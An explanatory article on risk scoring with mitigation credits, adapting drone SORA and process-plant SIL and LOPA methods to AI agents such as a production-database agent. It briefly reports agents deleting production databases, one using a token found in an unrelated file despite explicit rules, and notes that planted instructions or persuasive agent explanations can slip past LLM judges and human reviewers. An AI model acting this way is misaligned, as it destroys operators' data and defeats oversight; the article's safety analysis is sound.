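# Risk scoring with mitigation credits for AI agent deployments

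## What does it mean to give an AI agent credit for its mitigations?

Mitigation credits help a regulator, or a company's own safety staff, decide how much control an activity needs. They first assign the activity a risk class based on how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. The operator then shows what it has done to make harm less likely or less severe, and each accepted measure lowers the class by a set number of steps. Aviation authorities approve medium-risk drone flights this way, using a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), and process plants and carmakers use related methods. Researchers now propose similar scores for AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools, for example by running code, sending messages or changing data.

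### A database agent and its four mitigations

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its production database, which holds the live customer and order records the business runs on. The agent speeds up slow queries, clears out old records and repairs the nightly revenue report when it breaks. This work requires write access, which usually also lets the agent delete data. The agent needs read access too, so it could copy customer records into a log file or an email to an outsider.

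The company uses four mitigations. First, the agent has narrow permissions. Its account can edit rows in certain tables but cannot remove a table or touch the backups. Second, a rule filter compares every statement with a fixed list of forbidden patterns, such as a command that empties a whole table. Third, an LLM judge, a second language model, reads the proposed statement alongside the task and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. Fourth, an engineer has to approve anything the company has marked as risky. The filter, the judge and the engineer are all action gates, meaning they check a proposed action before it runs.

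People who build agent products already use mitigations like these. Of the 35 who took part in the study *The Perils of Agency* (2026), seven had users confirm, approve or revise what the agent did. One had built a validator agent to check that the main agent's explanation matched the steps it recommended, and some limited the agent to the data its user was allowed to see.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases in which an agent deleted a database: on the coding platform Replit in July 2025, at the education site DataTalks.Club in February 2026, and at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in April 2026. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database.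 The founder had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The hosting provider, Railway, says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that the token gave access to the customer's entire account. It also says that its API carried out deletions immediately, while its web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Kaya and colleagues observe that in all three cases the agent's instructions did not stop it, and a layer that the agent could not reach saved the data.

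### The vocabulary of risk

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. The database agent has two hazards, since it may delete the data or leak them. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Likelihood is how probable it is, or how often it would happen over a stated period. Risk combines severity and likelihood, usually by multiplying them when both are numbers, as Jahanian (2025) notes in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*. A deletion that costs $2 million and happens once in ten years is a risk of $200,000 a year.

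The stated period matters more for an agent than for most machines because agents act so often. If the database agent runs 1,000 statements a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a destructive mistake, the risk looks negligible per statement, but the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is roughly one in three.

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a standard reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides likelihood into the chance that a harmful event begins and the chance that it then does damage. Clearer instructions to the agent would lower the first chance by making destructive statements rarer. The filter, the judge and the engineer lower the second. A backup out of the agent's reach lowers severity rather than likelihood, because it can reduce the loss of a company's records to an afternoon's interruption.

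Initial risk is the risk before anyone counts the mitigations, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. A risk class is an ordered grade that stands for a range of risk. The safety glossary of NAVFAC, the US Navy's facilities command, gives a simple version, a "risk assessment code" that combines the severity of a hazard and the probability of a mishap into one number. The mitigation credit is the number of steps by which a scheme lowers the class for a mitigation that is in place. If the database agent starts in class 6 and the company earns three steps of credit, the agent ends in class 3 and faces the requirements of that class.

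"Residual risk" means different things in different fields, which could mislead readers. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business software, defines a guardrail's residual risk as the fraction of risky action sequences whose final, policy-breaking step still gets through. This miss rate doesn't account for severity or for how often risky sequences arise, so if an agent often starts them, the risk can stay high even when the guardrail scores well.

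Giving each mitigation a single credit is also a simplification. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) calculates residual risk separately for each class of threat, from the likelihood, the impact and the exposure left once controls are active. The database agent needs this separation because an account that cannot remove tables can still leak every customer's address if it can read them. Even for deletion alone, the value of narrow permissions depends on the details. Kaya and colleagues ran small open-weight models as database agents with the least-privilege setup that each database vendor documents. In a recount made after the main analysis, this setup removed the loss of original records on Valkey but left it almost unchanged on PostgreSQL and MySQL. On those two systems it forbade dropping tables but allowed deleting rows, and a good part of the loss came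 from row deletions prompted by an instruction planted in the data. A fixed one-point credit for narrow permissions would therefore be too high in one of these deployments and perhaps too low in another.

### Between word labels and probability models

Organisations can assess risk in words, in measured probabilities, or in something between the two. In the middle approach, which NIST calls semi-quantitative, the assessor uses bins, scales or representative numbers that have meaning only within the scheme. A score of 7 for the database agent is higher than a 5, but an insurer could not use it to set a premium.

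Word labels such as "low" and "high" are easy to explain to a manager, but they are coarse, and NIST warns that different experts may reach very different results unless each label is clearly defined or tied to examples. A full probability model supports proper comparisons of cost and benefit, but it takes expert time, and its rigour is partly illusory if some of the inputs are hidden guesses. Scores have some of both problems. In NIST's own example, 36 and 70 share a bin while 71 falls in the next one, even though NIST calls the difference between 36 and 70 significant and the difference between 70 and 71 insignificant. If the bin determines who must sign off on a deployment, that one-point difference can change who signs off, which gives people a reason to dispute it.

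The main reason to choose scores is that the data for anything better do not exist. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents and similar systems. The database company cannot use these records to work out how often agents delete databases, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The share of records involving harm is also a misleading guide to risk, because it depends on how the cases came to light. Among generative systems that acted themselves, 54% of the records on fully autonomous ones involved real harm, against 8% for assistants, but the two groups came to light in different ways. Across the whole catalogue, attacks in the wild and spontaneous failures had done harm in 179 of 202 records, compared with 5 of 285 for researchers' disclosures and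 demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues also left the performance of controls out of their statistics, because too few sources reported it.

A company should test its own mitigations instead, but confirming a low failure rate takes many trials. To be 95% confident that the LLM judge misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous statements, the company would have to show it about 3,000 of them and see it miss none. The model in *A Policy Algebra* can use such results, since it updates a prior estimate with the number of observed events and the number of trials. Until someone runs those trials, the estimate is mostly the prior, so it is arguably more honest to give the score only to the nearest factor of ten.

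Scores also make decisions comparable. A company with forty agents wants to rate the one that edits the database and the one that drafts newsletters on the same scale, and it wants two reviewers to give the same agent the same score. For this reason, NIST recommends using tables or other fixed rules to combine judgements, along with a written rationale for each value.

A risk score also helps people decide how much effort to spend. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, says in the core text of its drone method, *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), that the benefit of the whole process is that applicants and authorities can spend time and resources in proportion to the risk. An operator who flies over a large city near an airport has to demonstrate more than one who flies the same aircraft low over a closed test range. Bengio, Clare and colleagues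 (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, likewise want institutions to act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of AI risks. With agents, the scarce resource is often human attention. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many confirmation requests lead people to approve mechanically, and proposes a risk score to pick out the permitted actions that deserve an extra check. It also insists that a score must never replace a fixed prohibition. For example, if a company has decided that customer data may not leave its network without explicit approval, no score should override that rule.

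### Subtracting points, multiplying probabilities

Most credit schemes use a logarithmic scale, where each step represents a factor of ten. Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, says that drone operators may generally take one point off the ground risk class for a mitigation that cuts the risk by a factor of about ten. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, used the word "credit" in slides on the 2023 draft revision, where operators had to demonstrate ten times fewer people at risk to earn one point.

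The arithmetic is short. Let f be how often the agent would do the dangerous thing if nothing stood in its way, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the share of dangerous cases that each mitigation misses. The frequency that remains is

f × p₁ × p₂ × …

Jahanian gives the same product as the core of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the method that process plants use to decide how dependable a safety function must be. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

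log₁₀(remaining frequency) = log₁₀ f − c₁ − c₂ − …, where c = −log₁₀ p.

Each c is a credit. A mitigation that misses 1 case in 10 earns one point, and one that misses 1 in 100 earns two. Subtracting points on a form is therefore equivalent to multiplying probabilities, even if the form doesn't mention them. Severity fits the same scale, since a backup that makes the loss ten times smaller also earns one point.

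With invented figures, suppose the database agent would issue ten destructive statements a year, and each of its four mitigations misses 1 in 10.

| Mitigations counted | Points off | Share that gets through | Expected deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | All | 10 a year |
| Narrow permissions | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 a year |
| Also the rule filter | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 years |
| Also the LLM judge | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 years |
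| Also human approval | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 years |

On this scale, four fairly ordinary mitigations are enough to imply that the database should outlast the company. The scale can also be harsh, since an engineer who catches half of all bad statements earns only 0.3 points, which would round to zero in a scheme that uses whole points.

The bottom row assumes that the mitigations fail independently of one another, but the points do not show this assumption. Suppose only the LLM judge and the engineer check 1,000 dangerous statements. The judge misses 100, and the engineer sees only those 100. If the engineer is as likely to catch these as any others, 10 get through, which is 1 in 100 of the original 1,000. But these statements already looked harmless to the judge. If the reason also persuades the engineer, such as a plausible explanation that the agent attached, then 50 may get through,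 or all 100. If all 100 get through, the engineer has added nothing, and the pair deserves one point instead of the two that the form gives.

Two mitigations that each miss 1 case in 10 together miss 1 in 100 only if their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. The judge's miss rate must be multiplied by the engineer's miss rate on the cases the judge has missed, which testing the engineer separately does not reveal. For LOPA, Jahanian goes further and requires the layers to be independent both of one another and of the event that sets off the danger. An LLM judge built on the same model as the agent may not meet the second requirement, since whatever misled the agent could well mislead the judge.

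### Shared weaknesses and interested scorers

The PocketOS deletion shows how several mitigations could fail for the same reason. The agent deleted the disk under the database by calling the hosting provider, without sending the database a destructive statement. Four mitigations would have missed that call: a narrow database account, a rule filter on database statements, a judge that reviewed only those statements, and an engineer who did the same. The company could still have earned a point for each on a scoring form. The main technical question about mitigation credits for AI agents is whether the credits hold when mitigations share weaknesses and, if they hold only in part, how much the mitigations are worth together.

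The other question is who decides how much credit a mitigation earns. Someone has to judge whether the LLM judge misses 1 case in 10 or 1 in 3, and that person often wants the agent deployed soon. In the drone method, the applicant makes the assessment, but a public authority reviews it and may demand more. A company that scores its own database agent may involve no outsider. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for scoring agents in finance, has the owner of the business line assign the agent's impact score, from 1 to 10, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersign it. That is a real check, though both signatures come from inside the firm. If class 3 means quick approval and class 4 means an external review, a team whose honest total comes to class 4 needs only one more point of mitigation credit to avoid the review. With so little data on how well these mitigations work, it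 will be hard for anyone to prove that the point is undeserved.

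## How does the drone method turn mitigations into a lower risk class?

The aviation authorities in JARUS wrote SORA to try to settle such disputes in advance. It lists the mitigations that earn credit and states how many points each is worth, how much it must reduce the risk and who must check the claim. The current version, 2.5, dates from May 2024. It covers the "specific" category of drone flights, between the low-risk "open" category and the "certified" category, where the drone goes through aircraft certification.

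The method counts only deaths among people who have no part in the flight. JARUS's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with manned aircraft, the limit is one per ten million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace and one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. JARUS chose these figures to match the risk that manned aviation poses to the same people. Because the figures are rates, they do not cap the total, so drones that flew ten million hours a year could kill nine people a year on the ground and still meet the first target.

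### The starting class

The operator first maps the ground the drone could hit. This footprint includes the planned flight area, a margin for abnormal situations and a buffer where the drone should come down if the crew loses control. Under the simplest rule, the buffer is about as wide as the drone's maximum flying height. The operator then finds the most crowded part of the footprint and looks up the "intrinsic ground risk class", SORA's name for the initial risk on the ground.

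| People per km² | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s | Up to 20 m, 120 m/s | Up to 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

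The correct column is the leftmost one that fits both the drone's largest dimension, such as its wingspan, and its top speed. A controlled ground area contains only people involved in the flight.

This scale is logarithmic too. Each step down from the second row means about ten times as many people, and each step to the right means a critical area ten times as large. The critical area is roughly the patch of ground on which a crash would kill anyone present. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which contains the EU's edition of SORA, puts this area at 6.5 m² for a 1 m drone and 65 m² for a 3 m drone, up to 65,000 m² for a 40 m drone. If a 3 m drone crashed at a random spot in an area with 5,000 people per square kilometre, there would be about 0.3 people in its critical area on average. The class goes up by one each time that number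 grows tenfold.

### What earns a point

The operator may then subtract points for mitigations. M1 mitigations reduce the number of people at risk, and M2 mitigations make an impact less deadly.

| Mitigation | Low robustness | Medium robustness | High robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1(A) Sheltering: most people are under a roof | −1 | −2 | Not available |
| M1(B) Restrictions on the time and place of flights | Not available | −1 | −2 |
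| M1(C) The crew watches the ground and steers away from people | −1 | Not available | Not available |
| M2 Reduced effects of impact, for example through a parachute | Not available | −1 | −2 |

Each point again stands for a roughly tenfold cut in risk, so two points require a reduction of about 99%. The operator can claim the first sheltering point without changing the operation, because most people are already indoors. EASA cites a review of time-use studies which found that people generally spend at most 10% of their time outdoors. If the drone is too light to break through a roof, which EASA generally expects below 25 kg, about 90% of people are sheltered from it. This is an average over the day and year, so fewer people will be sheltered on a warm Saturday afternoon. For the second point, the operator has to restrict flying hours, for instance to night-time, and show that even more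 people are indoors then.

A mitigation's robustness is the lower of its integrity and its assurance. Integrity is how much the mitigation reduces the risk, and assurance is how well the applicant has shown that reduction. If a parachute prevents 99% of deaths but the applicant only declares that it does, its integrity is high but its assurance is low. Its robustness is therefore low, and M2 gets no credit at that level.

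At low assurance, the applicant declares that the mitigation meets the standard and provides evidence only if the authority asks for it. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, typically from tests or past operations. At high assurance, a competent third party, which may be the authority itself, must verify the claim. In the EU, high assurance for a parachute means that EASA has verified the design. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for OA Applicants* calls for an outside assessment of the claim that a drone over 25 kg will not break through roofs, even for operations in the two lowest classes.

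### From class 6 to class 4

Suppose an operator wants to deliver parcels with a 3 m drone that weighs less than 25 kg and has a top speed of 35 m/s. The route crosses a suburb with just under 5,000 people per square kilometre, so the operation starts in class 6. The operator declares that most residents will be indoors, which counts as sheltering at low robustness and lowers the class by one point to 5. The drone also carries a parachute, and its designer has test results showing that the parachute makes a crash about 90% less dangerous. This counts as M2 at medium robustness and lowers the class by another point, so the final ground risk class is 4.

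The operator also has to classify the airspace. In air risk class a, the drone should almost never meet a manned aircraft, while class d applies in places such as the area around an airport. EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023), a set of slides on the draft of version 2.5, puts urban airspace in class c even at low height and rural airspace below 150 m in class b. An operator can lower the class by limiting where and when the drone flies. Keeping the drone within the pilot's sight also lowers it by one, but never to class a. We assume that the parcel route ends up in class b.

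The ground and air classes together determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI and sets how much the operator has to prove. In effect, each class has a minimum SAIL, and the higher of the two applies.

| Minimum SAIL | Final ground risk class that calls for it | Air risk class that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or lower | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | None |
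| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | None |
| VI | 7 | d |

The two points lowered the SAIL from V to III. In air class c, they would have lowered it only to IV. In class d, it would have stayed at VI however many ground credits the operator earned, so a parachute cannot offset the air risk of a route past an airport.

The SAIL then sets the required robustness for each of 17 operational safety objectives, which cover the operator, the crew, the manufacturer and the drone. The objectives are numbered up to 24 because version 2.0 had 24.

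| Operational safety objective | At SAIL V | At SAIL III |
|---|---|---|
| 02 A competent manufacturer built the drone | High | Low |
| 04 Essential components meet an airworthiness design standard | Medium | Not required |
| 05 The design takes account of system safety and reliability | High | Low |
| 08 The operator has defined and validated procedures and follows them | High | High |
| 09 The crew has current training | High | Medium |

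Moving from SAIL V to SAIL III relaxes the requirements for 16 of the 17 objectives and leaves only number 08 unchanged. The operator would need high robustness for 14 objectives at SAIL V, but only for number 08 at SAIL III.

The credits let the operator use a drone that may lose control about a hundred times as often, on the grounds that each crash should kill about a hundredth as many people. An undeserved credit therefore raises the risk in two ways. If the parachute fails to open, for example, the people below lose its protection and are also exposed to a drone whose essential parts never had to meet a design standard.

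Containment requirements, which cover the measures that stop a drone from flying beyond its buffer, can become stricter as the SAIL falls. The operator must consider the adjacent area, which extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, or 6.3 km for the parcel drone. If 60,000 people gather outdoors within a kilometre of the flight area, a SAIL V operation needs low containment and a SAIL III operation needs medium. If more than 400,000 gather there, low containment is still enough at SAIL V, but the SAIL III operation falls outside the method's scope. This makes sense because the operator earned the credits for conditions inside the footprint, which may not hold in the adjacent area, and the people there are now exposed to a less reliable drone.

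### Limits on the credits

A mitigation that is in place but does not reduce the risk on the ground does not count, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Annex B* sets its integrity at "None". An applicant can claim more points than the table offers, but only at high robustness. For example, three points for M2 would require a 99.9% reduction.

M1 credits cannot lower an operation's class below the value for a controlled ground area, since no operator can have fewer bystanders below than in such an area. For example, an 8 m drone over land with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre starts in class 4. Flight restrictions at high robustness and ground observation together subtract three points, which would bring it to class 1, but it stops at class 2, the lowest value in its column. If an operation's final class is above 7, it falls outside SORA, and the operator has to discuss other options,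 such as certification, with the authority.

Two rules in the EU edition deal with independence. Medium-robustness sheltering already includes restricted flying hours, so an operator who claims it cannot also claim M1(B). Otherwise the operator could earn points twice for the same residents being asleep indoors. Under the second rule, no single failure should both cause a loss of control and weaken the M2 mitigation. A parachute that needs power from the same battery as the motors could break this rule, because a flat battery would both bring down the drone and disable the parachute. At medium robustness, however, the designer has to consider only probable failures.

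When several drones fly in relation to one another, as in a light show, JARUS recommends examining common-mode failures, where one cause affects many drones at once. The applicant and the authority then adapt the method as needed. This is sensible, but it leaves them to negotiate the size of the adjustment.

JARUS also expected some applicants to manipulate the map. The required containment depends on the average population density of the adjacent area, which begins where the buffer ends. An operator beside a town could extend the declared flight area over farmland the drone will never fly over, so that the adjacent area takes in more countryside and its average density drops. JARUS tells authorities to "notice and prevent" such cases.

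An operator who starts just above the edge of a population band can also earn a full point for a small reduction in population density. Despite the tenfold rule, EASA's 2023 slides show a delivery route that earns a point by moving from an area with 3,000 people per square kilometre to one with 2,450, a reduction of 18%, because the draft had a band edge at 2,500. The final version puts the edges elsewhere but still gives a point for reaching the next lower band, which JARUS describes as a factor of ten "in most cases".

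### Why the emergency response plan lost its credit

Version 2.0 had a third type of mitigation, M3, for an emergency response plan. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) applied that version to MEDIDELIVERY, a drone meant to fly over busy roads and crowded areas in a city. The SAIL was V with a plan and VI without one. The drone received no credit for M1 or M2. A softer impact would have helped a pedestrian, but a drone that came down on a busy road could still have caused a fatal accident.

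An emergency response plan deals with what follows a loss of control, for example by getting the emergency services to the scene quickly. By then, any collision with a person has usually happened. EASA said in its slides that a plan could reduce the number of people at risk "only in very special cases". JARUS removed the credit and moved the plan into objective 08, the only objective that did not become less strict in the parcel example. Operators still need a plan, but having one no longer lowers their risk class. Traficom had stopped accepting the plan at high robustness as a ground mitigation by September 2024, a year before the EU adopted version 2.5.

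In its slides, EASA also called the four points that version 2.0 gave for M1 at high robustness "unrealistic". *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models* (del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov, 2025) gives the new maximum for M1 as three. But the entries in the published table can still add up to four if an operator combines low-robustness sheltering, high-robustness restrictions and ground observation.

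### Adoption and criticism

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (2025) launched its version, UK SORA, on 23 April 2025 and said that 67 other countries used SORA. EASA's edition for the EU followed in September. In Britain, the method is one acceptable way to meet the legal duty to assess risk, according to the authority's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*.

Much of the criticism concerns population data. Cernan, Denele and Markert, from the consultancy Egis and the drone operator FlyingBasket, show that the risk class can depend on the size of the squares on the population map. A lone house with four residents gives a density of 4 people per square kilometre on a map with 1 km squares, but 100 on a map with 200 m squares, the size JARUS suggests for flights up to about 150 m high. In their main example, one house with five residents puts a rural footprint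 in the "under 500" band, although SORA's description of the landscape would fit "under 50". This raises the SAIL from III to IV for a 3 m drone in air class b.

They propose an optional correction that averages each square with its eight neighbours. If the neighbours are empty, the five residents count as about 14 people per square kilometre. JARUS already tells authorities to smooth maps that are finer than the suggested size, but that doesn't help here because 200 m is the suggested size. Applicants may also use satellite images or site visits to correct errors in a map, but this map shows the house correctly.

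The dispute is about whose risk matters. Operators used to average population density along the whole route, which fits a target of deaths per flight hour. As Cernan and colleagues report, JARUS's technical annex argues that such averaging suits manned aviation, where passengers are exposed for the whole flight, better than it suits people on the ground. People in a house are no safer because the fields around it are empty. But a drone that passes overhead for a few seconds once a week hardly endangers them, and a rule based only on the most crowded square doesn't account for such short exposure. EASA lets authorities accept arguments based on exposure time case by case, but tells them to consider the cumulative risk. That seems right, because many operators could each make the same argument about the same house.

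Population data can also be out of date. sUAS News' *Has UK SORA Made Drone Safety Better*, an anonymous opinion piece from May 2026, points out that the British census takes place every ten years, while a beach or a town square can fill up within hours. M1(B) partly addresses this by allowing operators to use historical or real-time data on where people are, and EASA said in 2023 that it was working on minimum requirements for providers of dynamic population maps. But applicants who have good reason to correct a map that shows too many people have little reason to correct one that shows too few, so authorities would have to look for undercounts themselves.

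Other complaints in the opinion piece are that SORA has become so complex that many operators need consultants, and that the fees are too high. The piece lists initial charges for 2026/27 of £10,380 at SAIL III and £17,300 at SAIL V. The two points in the parcel example would therefore save the operator £6,920 in fees, as well as the cost of the evidence. Del Estal Herrero and colleagues, who all worked for drone companies, also expect more paperwork for operators and authorities. They found that starting classes are generally higher in version 2.5 than in 2.0, by up to three points, so operators will need more mitigations to reach the same final class. EASA denied in its slides that classes had gone up by a point overall, arguing that operators can now choose from more mitigations and calculate their drone's actual critical area. Both claims can be true, but operators who rely on the extra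 mitigations have to document them.

The UK authority says the method is more transparent and consistent, and makes approvals easier and quicker to get. As an example of speed, it cites an earlier online service, launched in April 2024, where self-declaration cut the average processing time from 14 days to 30 minutes. That service did not handle full SORA applications, so it is weak evidence of how long those take.

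The opinion piece's weakest argument is that drones' safety record makes so much regulation unnecessary. The piece finds no clear evidence that a commercially operated multirotor drone has killed anyone in the UK, the EU or the US. But drones would have to fly about three million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that they meet the target of one death per million hours. The piece doesn't give the number of hours flown, or separate the effect of safer drones from the effect of the rules that kept them away from crowds.

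### What can be measured

People can argue about SORA in this much detail because many of its inputs are physical quantities. Anyone can check a drone's wingspan, mass and top speed. Censuses, surveys or satellite data provide population density, and time-use studies provide the share of people outdoors. Crash tests show how badly an impact would injure someone.

The critical area is also a physical quantity, although operators usually calculate it from the impact speed, the impact angle and the friction of the ground. In its 2023 slides, EASA calculated about 120 m² for the Penguin C, a 23 kg drone with a wingspan of 3.3 m, and concluded that it could use the 3 m column despite its slightly larger wingspan. The 2025 edition assumes 65 m² for that column, so a drone with a critical area of 120 m² would now belong in the 8 m column. The calculation's assumptions can also be disputed. A commenter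 on EASA's guidelines for critical areas objected that a drone flown into the ground under control could hit at a shallower angle than the model assumes and sweep a much larger area. EASA accepted the comment in part.

Other parts of SORA are matters of judgement. JARUS describes the air risk class as a qualitative classification of how often a drone would meet manned aircraft, and says that the SAIL is not quantitative. No formula shows that a SAIL III operation needs medium-robustness crew training or can do without an airworthiness standard for its essential components. JARUS bases the list of objectives on "the collected experience of many experts", but experts have only a few years of experience with AI agents in their current form.

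## How do safety integrity levels and protection layers earn credit?

Process plant engineers have spent decades counting how often valves, sensors and controllers fail, and they use the counts to decide how much credit a protection deserves. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set the rules. IEC 61508, which dates from 1998, applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and manufacturers use it to certify their products. IEC 61511 is the version for companies that design and run process plants.

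### Four levels for a safety function

A safety function is a task that a protection system performs to reach or keep a safe state when a particular hazardous event threatens. In a typical safety function, a sensor measures the pressure in a tank, a controller decides whether it is too high, and a valve closes the inlet. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, stresses that a safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a single safety function, not to the whole protection system. A plant cannot claim SIL 2 for this function if the sensor fails one time in twenty, however reliable the valve is.

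IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels on two scales. For functions that rarely have to act, it uses the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the protection fails when needed. For functions that act often or continuously, it uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | PFD | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | 1,000 to under 10,000 | 11 to 110 years |
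| SIL 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | 100 to under 1,000 | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | 10 to under 100 | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | 1 to under 10 | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Each safety integrity level (SIL) reduces risk by a further factor of ten, so a SIL 2 function takes at least two points off the risk score on the first scale. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, but many railway signalling functions meet it.

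For hardware, the PFD depends on testing as well as on quality. A valve that moves only in an emergency can be stuck for months before anyone notices. If it breaks at a rate of λ per hour and technicians test it every τ hours, it will on average have been broken for half the interval when they find out, which gives

PFD ≈ λ × τ / 2

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, use hypothetical but realistic failure rates for a sensor, a controller and a valve that together fail 4.1 times per million hours. With one test a year, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.018, which is SIL 1. Testing every 2,439 hours, or 3.6 times a year, lowers the PFD to 0.005, which is SIL 2, because failures are found and repaired sooner, even though the equipment fails at the same rate.

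Under the standards, this calculation alone is not enough to establish the level, because an optimistic failure rate makes the PFD too low. The standards also require redundant hardware. Under IEC 61511, a SIL 3 function must still work after one dangerous fault, and a SIL 4 function must still work after two.

### Which scale suits an action gate?

IEC 61511 puts a function in low-demand mode if demands on it occur at most once a year, and in high-demand mode if they occur more often. A function in continuous mode keeps the process safe as part of normal operation.

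An action gate can run thousands of times a day and still be in low-demand mode, because not every run is a demand. Lundteigen and colleagues interpret a demand as a state or event that requires the function to respond. A pressure sensor takes readings all day, but only a reading above the limit is a demand. Likewise, the database agent's gate may check 1,000 statements a day, but only the destructive ones are demands. If one statement in a million is destructive, the gate faces a demand about once every three years and is in low-demand mode. At ten destructive statements a year, it would be in high-demand mode.

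IEC 61511 allows either scale for high demand and contains no guidance on choosing between them, but the choice can change the required SIL. Lundteigen and colleagues work through the example of a drum that collects gas for a flare, with an automatic valve backed up by a mechanical one. The automatic function needs a PFD of 0.005 (SIL 2) at two demands a year and 0.0005 (SIL 3) at twenty. On the hourly scale, the same assumptions give a target of about 1,140 failures per billion hours, which is SIL 1 regardless of the demand rate.

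The hourly scale fits a device that works until it breaks. Once the valve has jammed, the next demand causes the accident, so it makes little difference whether there are two demands a year or twenty. An LLM judge, by contrast, misses some dangerous statements and catches others, so accidents increase in proportion to the number of dangerous statements.

For a busy gate, it makes sense to use the hourly bands but calculate the hourly rate from the gate's miss rate and its traffic. A judge that misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous statements would be SIL 2 on the PFD scale. If it faces ten dangerous statements a year, it lets through one per century, or about 1,140 per billion hours, which is SIL 1 on the hourly scale. If it faces ten a day, it lets through between three and four a year, about forty times the limit for SIL 1. An attacker who can plant instructions in the agent's data can raise the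 number of dangerous statements from ten a year to ten a day without changing the judge, and a vendor that quotes only the PFD would hide the resulting rise in misses.

In the flare example, the PFD method requires nearly two tests between demands, and 18 if the tolerable accident rate is ten times lower. Lundteigen and colleagues consider that unrealistic, partly because so many tests would wear out the equipment. Testing doesn't wear out a software gate, so a company can test one every night. However, if it runs the same test statements each time, it learns only whether the gate has changed.

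### From a trigger to a target

Plants decide which level a function needs with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which compares the product of the triggering frequency and the layers' PFDs with the frequency the company will tolerate. Any gap becomes the requirement for a new function:

required PFD = tolerable frequency / (f × p₁ × p₂ × …)

Here f is the frequency of the triggering event and each p is the PFD of a layer already in place. Suppose a pressure regulator upstream of a tank fails once in ten years. The tank's ordinary control system should then close the inlet, and if it doesn't, a mechanical relief valve should open. Each of these two layers fails 1 time in 10.

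| Stage | Frequency per year |
|---|---|
| The regulator fails | 0.1 |
| The control system also fails (PFD 0.1) | 0.01 |
| The relief valve also fails (PFD 0.1) | 0.001 |
| Tolerable frequency | 0.000005 |

The plant still needs to cut the accident frequency by a factor of 200, so the new function needs a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. A SIL 2 rating alone is not enough, because a function with a PFD of 0.009 is also SIL 2 but would leave the frequency at 0.000009 a year, almost twice the target.

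Real tanks have several triggers, so analysts give each its own row and add up the results before comparing the total with the target. In Lundteigen's example, the existing protections leave one accident in 833 years across all triggers, while the tolerable rate is one in 10,000 years. Adding a function with a PFD of 0.05, which is SIL 1, reduces the rate to one in 16,667 years. If analysts compared each row with the whole target instead, every row could meet it even when the total exceeded it.

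With a separate row for each trigger, analysts must also ask whether each layer works against that trigger. If a layer doesn't, they enter 1 in its column, and it gets no credit in that row. For the database agent, one row might cover a misunderstood task and another a planted instruction. A deletion through the hosting provider, as at PocketOS, would need its own row, and all four mitigations would get a 1 there if they covered only database statements.

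### What a layer must do to count

A plant usually has many more safeguards than layers that earn credit. A GE manual lists the four tests in IEC 61511 as independence, specificity, dependability and auditability. CCPS, the American industry body that developed LOPA, also includes access security and management of change among its core attributes. By convention, a layer must reduce the frequency at least tenfold.

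The strictest test is whether a layer is independent of the trigger and of the other layers. If several layers could fail from the same cause, Primatech, a process safety consultancy, advises crediting only one of them. Under that rule, two LLM judges built on the same model would earn one credit between them, however well each did in its own test.

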